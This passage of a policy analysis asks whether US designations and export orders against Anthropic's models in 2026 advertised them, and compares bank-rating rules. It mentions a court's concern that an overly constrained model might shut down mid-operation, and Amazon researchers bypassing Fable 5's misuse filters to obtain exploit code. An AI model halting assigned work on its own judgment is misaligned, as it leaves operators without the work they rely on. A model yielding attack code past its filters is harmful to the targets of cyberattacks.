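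Congress wrote the law behind this letter in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging such systems. The Pentagon argued in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic had become hostile and might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed in court that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

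Customers therefore learned nothing from the designation about how powerful Claude was. Hegseth's alternative threat, to force Anthropic to supply Claude, was a stronger sign of its value, because a government does not force a company to supply something it can do without. Hegseth also told Anthropic at the 24 February meeting that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation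 to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ban on use by other agencies and the order against contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic remained blocked. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

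### Claude's rise to first place in Apple's US store

On Saturday 28 February, the day after the announcements, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, which makes Saturday's downloads about twice Thursday's. Anthropic said it had broken its record for daily sign-ups every day that week, free users had increased by more than 60% since January, and paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

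Claude's rise was not a denial effect, because the government had not stopped ordinary people from using it. It was not all a label effect either, because Claude had been climbing for weeks. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement on 8 February that mocked ads in chatbots, and within days the app rose from 41st to 7th place in the store. The record sign-ups also began before the designation. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* notes that Claude was already doing very well, especially with businesses, after several product launches.

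Sympathy with Anthropic's stance could have attracted customers even without an official label. Amodei's refusal was public on Thursday, most of a day before the president's post, so some of Friday's extra downloads probably came before the designation. Somebody chalked "you give us courage" outside the company's San Francisco offices, praising the refusal rather than the model.

Many people were also angry with OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal a few hours after Hegseth's post. A Reddit post telling people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios. Sensor Tower estimated that nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. Claude was the obvious replacement for people leaving ChatGPT in protest.

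Hourly download figures for that Friday evening would help to separate these causes, because the designation was public for a few hours before OpenAI's deal was. The government's attack turned a contract dispute into national news, and the publicity must have brought Anthropic some users. These users seem to have been supporting a company under attack by a government, as Chinese customers did when they bought Huawei phones in 2019. There is little sign that they thought the Pentagon had certified Claude as dangerous.

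### Business customers after the designation

Business customers had more to lose than people downloading a free app, and more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic with what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, which had nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic feared that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Anthropic had reason to stress the harm because it was seeking an injunction, but trade associations for government contractors also told the court that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

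In the wider market, Anthropic kept gaining customers. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, measures how many of its American customers pay each AI developer.

| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

The early figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, and the April figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* observed that Anthropic's growth had sped up after the designation and concluded that businesses had disregarded the government's threat.

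Most of this acceleration came before the designation, however. Ramp put the gap between the two developers at 11 points in February. If OpenAI's share that month was close to its January and March levels, Anthropic's was between 24% and 25%. That would mean Anthropic gained about five points in February, nearly all of it before the announcement on the 27th, and about six in March. The designation might account for the extra point, but so might other events that month. Ramp's data is also a poor guide to large defence contractors, which had the most to fear from the designation.

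Parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, for its capability, despite the administration's label. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude around the end of February. By mid-April, NASA and the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the Pentagon, where the designation had the most force, said by mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

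### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong filters against misuse in cyberattacks, and supplied Mythos 5, with fewer filters, to a small group of trusted organisations. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company had to get a licence before supplying either model to any country outside the US or to any foreigner anywhere, or face criminal and civil penalties.

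The licence requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law treats showing them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide that evening, even for Americans, who did not need a licence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to its customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

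Accounts of the legal basis differ. Bloomberg describes laws that let the government control civilian technology that a hostile country's military could use for intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists two grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets officials tell a company it needs a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

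Both grounds went further than existing practice. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

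Lutnick's letter also set no capability threshold. It named two products without giving a reason, so outsiders had to guess what officials had concluded about the products, as they often must with the Entity List.

### What the government feared

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes how the report led to the order.

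There was a reasonable case for acting quickly, since officials could restore access after an investigation but could not undo a cyberattack. Millions of people could already use Fable 5, and only filters kept them from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general sale. If one method had got past the filters within days of the release, another might have unlocked those abilities. Mayer Brown questioned the order's legal reach but thought public reports of what the models could do gave the fear about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

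Anthropic replied that the flaws described in the report were minor and that weaker models could find them. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could also write the one piece of attack code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's own testing centre had found the filters extraordinarily strong.

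Anthropic has the better evidence about the bypass itself, although it ran most of the tests. Its answer is weaker on what somebody might find next, because it said when it released Fable 5 that perfect protection was probably impossible and that people would probably eventually find a bypass that unlocked a wide range of abilities. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether a narrow failure justifies withdrawing a product before anyone has shown a serious failure, and less about the facts.

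Some observers suspected that the dispute with the Pentagon had influenced the order, while others thought Anthropic had invited the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Claims of danger that help advertise a product can evidently also attract regulators.

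### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's staff met officials by video, and its engineers went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining licence requirements, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, implying that the risks had changed.

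The main technical change was a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide computing power for government research. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

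Fable 5 was therefore slightly less convenient when it returned, and there was a known risk that it could become unavailable again. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed nationality-based controls on AI use. A business considering a purchase would have seen these as drawbacks.

### The comparison with Apple's tanks

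A few days into the shutdown, Business Insider's *Apple once faced a US export control on its 'supercomputer.'* (2026) described how Apple used the export limit to sell the Power Mac G4. The article suggested that having a product powerful enough to worry the government could have some benefit for Anthropic, if it could settle its dispute and bring the models back. It acknowledged the most important difference, that Apple could keep selling its computers.

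While the order on Fable 5 was in force, Anthropic could not sell the model to anyone. Apple had presented the G4 as exceptional, but Anthropic argued in its statements of 12 and 30 June that what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon tests was ordinary and that cheaper models could do it too. That was a sensible defence against an export control, but a poor way to use the model's danger to sell it. Anthropic did say in June that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, but Mythos 5 was not on general sale.

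Customers probably learned little about performance from the order. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, and anyone who followed AI had already seen the UK AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview in April. Even an accurate label barely changes the opinion of a buyer who is already confident, as in the earlier Bayes example.

Use of Fable 5 after its return does not suggest a rush. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Ramp's economist Kharazian examined businesses' daily usage and warned that even his estimates were probably too high, because the companies in the sample were more technical than most. Price is a likely reason. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, about 14 times the $3.48 that DeepSeek charged for its V4 Pro. Anthropic had also included limited use of Fable 5 in several subscriptions until 7 July, so heavy use out of curiosity in the first week would be weak evidence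 of lasting demand.

### Calls for sovereign AI

The shutdown strengthened calls abroad for sovereign AI, meaning AI models and computing power that a country controls and no foreign government can switch off. Nolan (2026) collects reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

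These politicians were responding to the loss of access, or to the fear of losing it again. None of them argued that Europe should want such a model because Washington had called it dangerous. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, came closest when he said that the most capable models now helped to decide who won wars. But he was talking about capability, and his examples were drones and cyber security, not the American order.

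The European Union's main policy, the Technological Sovereignty Package, also predated the order. The European Commission had published it on 3 June, nine days earlier. The Commission aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and foresees €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Nolan reports that the Commission had not yet decided how to finance this, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

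Speeches require little commitment, so money and legislation are better evidence that the order accelerated a race. The two main laws in the package need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The EU's first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force, so the new laws were very unlikely to take effect by December 2026. The €422 billion is an estimate of the investment needed and should not count as money that the order released. Much of it would have to come from companies and national budgets.

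By 16 June, four days after the order, the press reported that Mistral, which many of these politicians hoped would compete with the Americans, was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Investors rarely agree on a price that quickly, so the talks had almost certainly begun before the order. The order may still have strengthened Mistral's case to investors. A final valuation well above the one reported in June would be some evidence that it did.

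Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had "never really felt" it. She doubted that Europe should respond by racing and suggested smaller, more efficient models instead. If governments took that advice, the order would increase spending on European AI without producing many direct rivals to Fable 5.

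Asian governments had started earlier too. South Korea already had a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models when Sung Kim, the founder of the Korean start-up Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" that week. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan, which had only just gained access to Mythos, suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences. Switching to another American supplier would be a denial effect, but it would leave Japan no less dependent on Washington.

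### Zhipu's shares and Chinese open models

Shares in Zhipu, which is itself on the Entity List, rose by 33% in Hong Kong on Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the order. The company took the opportunity to promote models that anyone can download, saying on social media that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" or be subject to withdrawal.

The timing fits a denial effect well, since customers who could lose an American model overnight might prefer one they could keep on their own computers. But Zhipu had also just released a new model, GLM-5.2, and analysts had upgraded its shares, which had earlier fallen by half. A share that falls from 100 to 50 and then gains 33% is still at about 67, so some investors may have been buying back at a lower price. Comparing MiniMax's shares that day could help separate these causes, provided MiniMax had no news of its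 own.

Chinese models were already popular. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many different models, the four most used in the week before Gordon wrote were all Chinese, from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. The order came late on that week's Friday, so it can have had very little effect on the ranking. A MiniMax model had also ranked first on OpenRouter for February. People usually chose Chinese models because they were cheaper, though they were still weaker. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best.

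Analysts expected the order to help Chinese developers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that companies and governments would look at models from outside the United States until the US government explained how it would judge American ones. That is plausible, because a user who has lost one model without warning has good reason to have a backup ready. However, the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had a substitute from the same company.

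### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said that officials had asked for the limited release and that it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

The request fitted a policy that predated the order on Fable 5. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The dispute with Anthropic probably made both OpenAI and the officials more careful. If so, its immediate effect on competition among American developers was to delay OpenAI's product.

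Despite the delayed release, OpenAI may still have been developing its next model as fast as it could. The delay is also not evidence that developers wanted the government's attention for its prestige. OpenAI called the delay a "short-term step" (quoted by Mayer Brown) and made clear that it wanted to sell the model more widely.

### Anthropic's sales, valuation and stock market listing

Investors at first treated the June order as bad news. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing about two weeks earlier, and Kahn suggested that buyers might wonder whether the government would keep singling out the company's models. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune. Semafor wrote that most of Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire, but that it was now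 unable to sell one of its main products while preparing to sell shares.

The order seems to have hurt Anthropic only briefly. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the order had hardly changed the most likely outcome, a listing in late 2026 at about $1.1 trillion, but had made very bad outcomes more probable. It judged that most of this added risk disappeared once the controls were lifted. Anthropic then listed about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast, at a considerably higher price.

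| Date in 2026 | Event | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February, before the Pentagon's designation | Funding round | $380 billion |
| Shortly before the June order | Funding round | $965 billion |
| 18 November | Shares priced for the listing | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First trades, 34% higher | About $2.0 trillion |

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 per share, above its planned range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic and existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares and raised $81 billion, the most of any listing on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The shares opened 34% above the IPO price (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*).

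The company's value more than doubled between the Pentagon's designation and the export order, and rose by more than half between the order and the listing. The designations did not stop investors from buying, but they are a poor explanation for the rise, because revenue was growing very fast and investors were eager for AI shares in general. SpaceX held the previous record for a listing, about $75 billion, and no official had called it a supply chain risk.

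The securities filing that Anthropic made on 2 November gives a better view of demand. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, about 47% more than in the second quarter, which in turn was about 144% above the first. That implies

- second quarter: 17 / 1.47 ≈ $11.6 billion
- first quarter: 17 / (1.47 × 2.44) ≈ $4.7 billion.

Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and by about $5.4 billion in the third. The second quarter came after the Pentagon's designation, and the shutdown took up its last 18 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so there was little established revenue to lose. The designation may have cost Anthropic some contracts, and the company told the appeals court that the losses came to billions of dollars, but growth elsewhere exceeded any such loss.

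Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so if the June order worked as publicity, the effect should have appeared in the third quarter. Instead, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed. One possible reason is competition from OpenAI's newer models. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power, since it blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If so, its revenue may understate demand, as Apple's shipments did during the G4 chip shortage. Comparing Fable 5's sales with those of earlier Anthropic models in their first three months would be a fairer test than looking at total revenue.

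### The NSA's request in December

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks.

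It is too early to tell whether the request will make rivals more interested in the subject. The request concerns research rather than a product on sale, so orders can't be used to measure interest. Bostrom's attention hazard is plausible here, because a spy agency's alarm suggests that there is something worth finding. But other laboratories could have learned the same from the companies' own results. New cryptography teams or computing budgets at other developers in 2027 would be useful evidence, provided that dates show whether the developers planned them before the request became public.

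## Ways to designate a dangerous AI model without advertising it

The American orders of 2026 named one company, gave outsiders few reasons and, in June, cut off the company's customers. Officials could have handled each of these differently. A regulator that wants to restrain a dangerous model without making it more desirable has six main choices, which affect different mechanisms.

| Choice | Quieter option | What it weakens | Main cost |
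|---|---|---|---|
| Public or confidential designation | Confidential | Certification and attention | Less public scrutiny; possible leaks |
| General threshold or order naming one model | General threshold | News coverage and sympathy for the company | Covers harmless models and misses some dangerous ones |
| One number or several criteria | Several criteria | Target-setting | Harder to predict and to defend in court |
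| Fixed line or one that moves with the frontier | Fixed line | Certification, as ordinary models cross it | Paperwork for ordinary models |
| Duties on the developer or refusal of access | Duties | Denial effect | Dangerous users may still get the model |
| Acting alone or with allies | With allies | Denial effect, since fewer foreign suppliers can step in | Slow agreement and a more authoritative label |

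The aims of informing officials and not advertising the model can conflict. An accurate label is the most useful to officials, but it is also the best advertisement, because buyers learn the most from it too. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because sellers can profit from a government's good opinion of a bank or share.

### Bank grades that banks may not reveal

American examiners grade every bank from 1, the best, to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). The law forbids a bank to advertise its grade, even if it is a 1. According to OCC (2019), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, examination reports are the agency's property, and a bank normally needs written permission to disclose one. Section 4.37(b) of the agency's rules extends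 the ban to "any representations concerning the report", which includes hints.

Insurers still asked banks for their grades, or insisted on them, before insuring the banks' directors against lawsuits. The Federal Reserve and three other agencies responded with the *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005). The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, reminded banks that they could not comply without permission. OCC (2005) told them to refer insurers to public information, such as banks' quarterly financial reports. The government therefore keeps a bank's grade secret even though the facts about the bank are largely public.

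Such a ban has to cover both good and bad grades. If disclosure were optional, banks with a 1 would reveal it, and insurers would assume that every other bank had a 2 or worse. Banks with a 2 would then reveal theirs, and so on until only the worst kept quiet. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it let developers choose whether to keep a designation confidential, because those proud of the label would announce it.

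The equivalent for AI would be for the regulator to keep its conclusions about each model confidential while letting developers publish their own test results. President Biden's 2023 order came close, since developers reported to the government privately. A confidential designation does less to certify that a model is powerful and draws less attention to it, and developers still have to meet any duties that come with the designation.

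Anonymity would be harder to preserve for AI models than for banks. Every quarter the FDIC publishes the number of "problem banks", those rated 4 or 5, without naming them. A few dozen problem banks are hard to pick out among more than 4,000 banks. If a regulator announced that three AI models were exceptionally dangerous, most people in the industry could guess which ones, because so few companies train the largest models. New filters or a delayed release might also reveal which models were meant.

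### "Registered" does not mean "approved"

A company that sells shares to the American public must usually register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sellers could easily present registration as an official recommendation, so Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 provides that it does not mean the SEC has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to, such security", and makes it unlawful to tell a prospective buyer that it does. The SEC also requires the prospectus to state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

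Similarly, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 bars registered investment advisers from implying that the government has recommended or approved them. They may say that they are registered, provided they do not misrepresent what registration means.

A rule for AI could work the same way. A developer could state that its model is on the EU's systemic-risk list, but could not present the listing as an official finding that the model is safe or the best available. This would cost little and leave the list public. It would also suit a threshold based on training computation, because a model can cross it without anyone in government having examined the model.

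The securities rule can stop sellers from inventing an endorsement, but it would do less for a designation based on tests. The SEC's disclaimer is true because the agency does not judge whether a share is a good investment. If officials had tested a model and found that it could break into well-protected networks, a disclaimer would not make that finding less informative. A buyer in the earlier Bayes example would still be right to raise their estimate of the chance that the model was top class from 20% to 69%.

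### What investors made of the list of important banks

Each November, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, publishes a list of banks whose failure would seriously disrupt the world's finances. Banks on the list must accept closer supervision and hold more capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The list is probably the closest existing parallel to a public list of systemic-risk AI models, because being on it is both a warning and a mark of importance.

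In *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) tracked the share prices of the 300 largest banks in 52 countries at the time of 12 announcements. News of the tougher rules lowered the value of the banks they would cover, but the official naming of those banks partly offset the loss, so in this case a danger label made the banks more attractive to investors.

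Banks probably gained from being named for financial reasons rather than prestige, since investors seem to have concluded that governments would rescue any bank on the list. The Swiss Finance Institute's summary *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective* (2015) reports that banks with more government ownership gained less, which makes sense if investors already expected the state to save them. Banks that faced higher capital requirements also seemed to gain less.

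Later work suggests the gain is less dependable. *On Becoming an O-SII (“Other Systemically Important Institution”)* examined a similar European list. Shares in the named banks fell at first, apparently because investors expected the rules to reduce profits, but investors changed their view within days. *The value of being systemically important* found that share prices did not always rise and that the latest announcement in its sample had the weakest effect. *GSIB Status and Corporate Lending* (Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang, 2020) cites a study by Abreu and Gulamhussen that found no unusual returns around the first official list in November 2011.

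The disagreement may arise partly because investors already knew most of the names. The Financial Times had printed a leaked list in November 2009. It included 13 of the European banks studied in *Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* (Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues, 2020), and 11 of those were also among the 17 on the official list two years later. The study followed share prices and the cost of insuring banks' debts against default until 2017. Around the early announcements, that cost moved less for the named banks than for others. The later lists produced no clear pattern, perhaps because they contained little news.

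An AI model on a public list would not gain the same benefit, because no government has promised to rescue its developer. That could change if being listed also brought government contracts, cheap electricity or protection from bankruptcy. Regulators who want to avoid advertising dangerous models should not tie such benefits to being listed.

Publishing a list on the same date each year should also attract less attention than making a separate announcement whenever a model crosses a threshold. According to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), the list of 25 November 2026 kept all five Chinese banks in the same buckets as the year before. But AI models change faster than banks, so an annual list might consist largely of models that their developers had already replaced.

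### Did the banks become safer?

Higher share prices would matter less if the designation still made banks more careful. Degryse and colleagues compared lending by 81 large international banks in the year before and after the first official list. The named banks reduced their lending to risky companies by 8% relative to the others. The reduction came from banks that could expect relatively low capital requirements, so Degryse and colleagues attribute it to closer supervision. They also note that being officially listed as important might have encouraged recklessness, but the duties that came with the listing evidently outweighed that effect.

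Banks not named in the Financial Times leak cut their lending to a given firm or industry by 10 to 11%, while those correctly named cut theirs by only about 3 to 5%, probably because they had begun to adjust earlier. Anyone studying an AI designation would therefore need to know when the developer first expected it, which may be long before the official date.

The drawback of safer lending was that risky companies that depended on the named banks increased their investment 5.4% less than similar companies that did not. Two other studies that Degryse and colleagues mention found no fall in the banks' total lending, so the banks may have shifted towards safer customers. It is encouraging for an AI regulator that supervision can change a designated organisation's behaviour even when the designation is public and somewhat flattering.

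### A score that moves with the industry

The list of important banks relies on several criteria and a moving line. Regulators compare each bank with a sample of the world's largest in five equally weighted categories: size, connections to other institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, business across borders and complexity. In simplified form,

score = 10,000 × the bank's average share of the sample's total.

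A bank normally joins the list when it scores 130, which means it accounts for an average of 1.3% of the total, though supervisors can use their judgement. If every bank doubles in size, the scores don't change. The list had 29 banks in 2011, and Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026) reports that it has 29 for 2026.

In 2023, EU officials chose a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations for AI models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. An outdated threshold gives developers little to boast about, but it wastes officials' attention on ordinary models. Raising the threshold as models improve would focus that attention on the most advanced ones, but it would also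 give developers more reason to boast about passing it.

Using several criteria mainly makes the designation harder to treat as a target. "The first model above 10²⁶" is easier to boast about, or for a ministry to adopt as a goal, than a score built from five categories. The AI Act already lists other criteria for the Commission to use when it designates a model individually, including test results, the amount of training data and the number of users. Under one of them, a model counts as having a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Including this criterion makes the label less flattering because it has little to do with how clever a model is.

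Firms can still manipulate a complicated score. In a study described by Degryse and colleagues, Behn and colleagues found that European banks lowered their scores in the last quarter of the year, apparently to look less important when regulators measured them. These banks expected to lose more from the duties than they would gain from the label. AI developers could do something similar if officials counted users or tested models on a known date, so unannounced measurements would be better.

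The public also needs a way to check a complicated score. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) points readers to the thirteen indicators behind the scores, which regulators publish for every bank in the sample. Because investors can already see these figures, the list adds little information about a bank's size or complexity. AI developers keep many of the equivalent figures secret, so buyers would learn more from a public list of models based on them.

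### MetLife's lawsuit

In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important, which put it under Federal Reserve supervision. The council had examined MetLife individually rather than applying a formula to every insurer. MetLife sued the following month, saying the council had relied on "unsupported guesswork" and vague standards (Courthouse News). Two other insurers, AIG and Prudential, had the same status but did not challenge it in court (Business Insurance, 2016).

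Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled MetLife's designation on 30 March 2016. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) explains that the council had not analysed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, although its guidelines required this. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.

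MetLife evidently thought that being officially designated as important was not worth the supervision that came with it. Investors seem to have agreed, since its shares rose by about 5% on the day of the ruling. GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, sold most of its business, and the council removed its designation in June 2016. Both cases are good evidence that businesses don't generally welcome danger labels, though insurers may have expected less government help than banks.

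The case also shows that when officials name one organisation, they have to justify their decision about it, and the organisation has every reason to fight them in public. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic gave no reason, so it would have been hard to defend by the standard Collyer applied to the council. A general threshold avoids much of this, because a developer can dispute only whether the threshold is lawful or whether its model exceeds it.

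Officials will still sometimes need to name a model, since a threshold misses dangerous models that developers trained cheaply. If they explain the decision promptly and narrowly, people would have less room to speculate about what the model can do. The European Commission must consider a developer's request to reassess a designation, but only if the developer has new reasons and at least six months have passed. By then the developer may no longer sell the model.

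### Supervising a model or withholding it

Imposing duties on a developer leaves its customers with a working product, so they have no new reason to build or buy a substitute. Refusing them the product creates a denial effect, which the other choices can do little to prevent. Better wording in the June order would not have prevented the calls for sovereign AI, because customers would still have lost access to Fable 5.

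The European Commission's powers to evaluate AI models and restrict access to them took effect in August, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission could restrict access only when filters, monitoring and security cannot reduce the danger enough. It could also restrict only a model's dangerous function, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra without its most advanced cyber abilities.

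Customers who learn of a coming restriction can stockpile chips, but not access to a model that runs on the developer's computers. Advance notice is therefore less risky for such models, and it gives customers time to adapt. It is riskier for models that anyone can download, because people could copy them within hours of an announcement.

Acting with allies also reduces the denial effect by leaving buyers fewer foreign alternatives. European companies could sell "ITAR-free" satellites because their governments had not adopted the American rules, and foreign availability weakened several other controls too. The FSB's list avoids this problem by applying to banks in all the major financial centres. But international agreement can be slow. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for better supervision of such banks in November 2008, and the first official list came three years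 later. If AI training computation kept growing fourfold a year, it would increase 64-fold in that time.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports a Finnish-Norwegian proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty more countries have signed it, but the United States opposes international regulation. A joint designation without the countries that make the best models would have limited reach, although developers would still have to meet its duties wherever members made them a condition of sale. A joint designation would also be a more impressive label than one from a single government, so allies have reason to agree on duties first and publicity later.

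### How much extra development would cancel the benefit?

Collyer's reasoning about costs also applies to the effects of labels. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* explains that a regulator that ignores costs cannot know whether a designation does significantly more harm than good. The harm from an AI label includes any additional dangerous development it causes.

In a hypothetical example, suppose ten dangerous models each have a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. The expected number of incidents is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. If regulators designate all ten and the resulting duties reduce each model's risk by a fifth, to 0.8%, the expected number falls to 0.08.

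Suppose the label also inspires other developers to build similar models. If those models are under the same duties, 2.5 extra models would bring the total back to 0.1 (12.5 × 0.008 = 0.1), a 25% increase in development. If the new developers are beyond the regulator's reach, two extra models at the original 1% risk are enough, a 20% increase. If those developers are also careless and their models are twice as risky, one extra model cancels the benefit.

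In general, if the duties reduce risk by a fraction d, the break-even increase is

- d/(1 − d) when the extra models are under the same duties
- d/k when they are not, where k is how risky each extra model is compared with an original model before the duties.

| Invented reduction in risk from the duties | Extra models under the same duties | Extra models without duties | Without duties and twice as risky |
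|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

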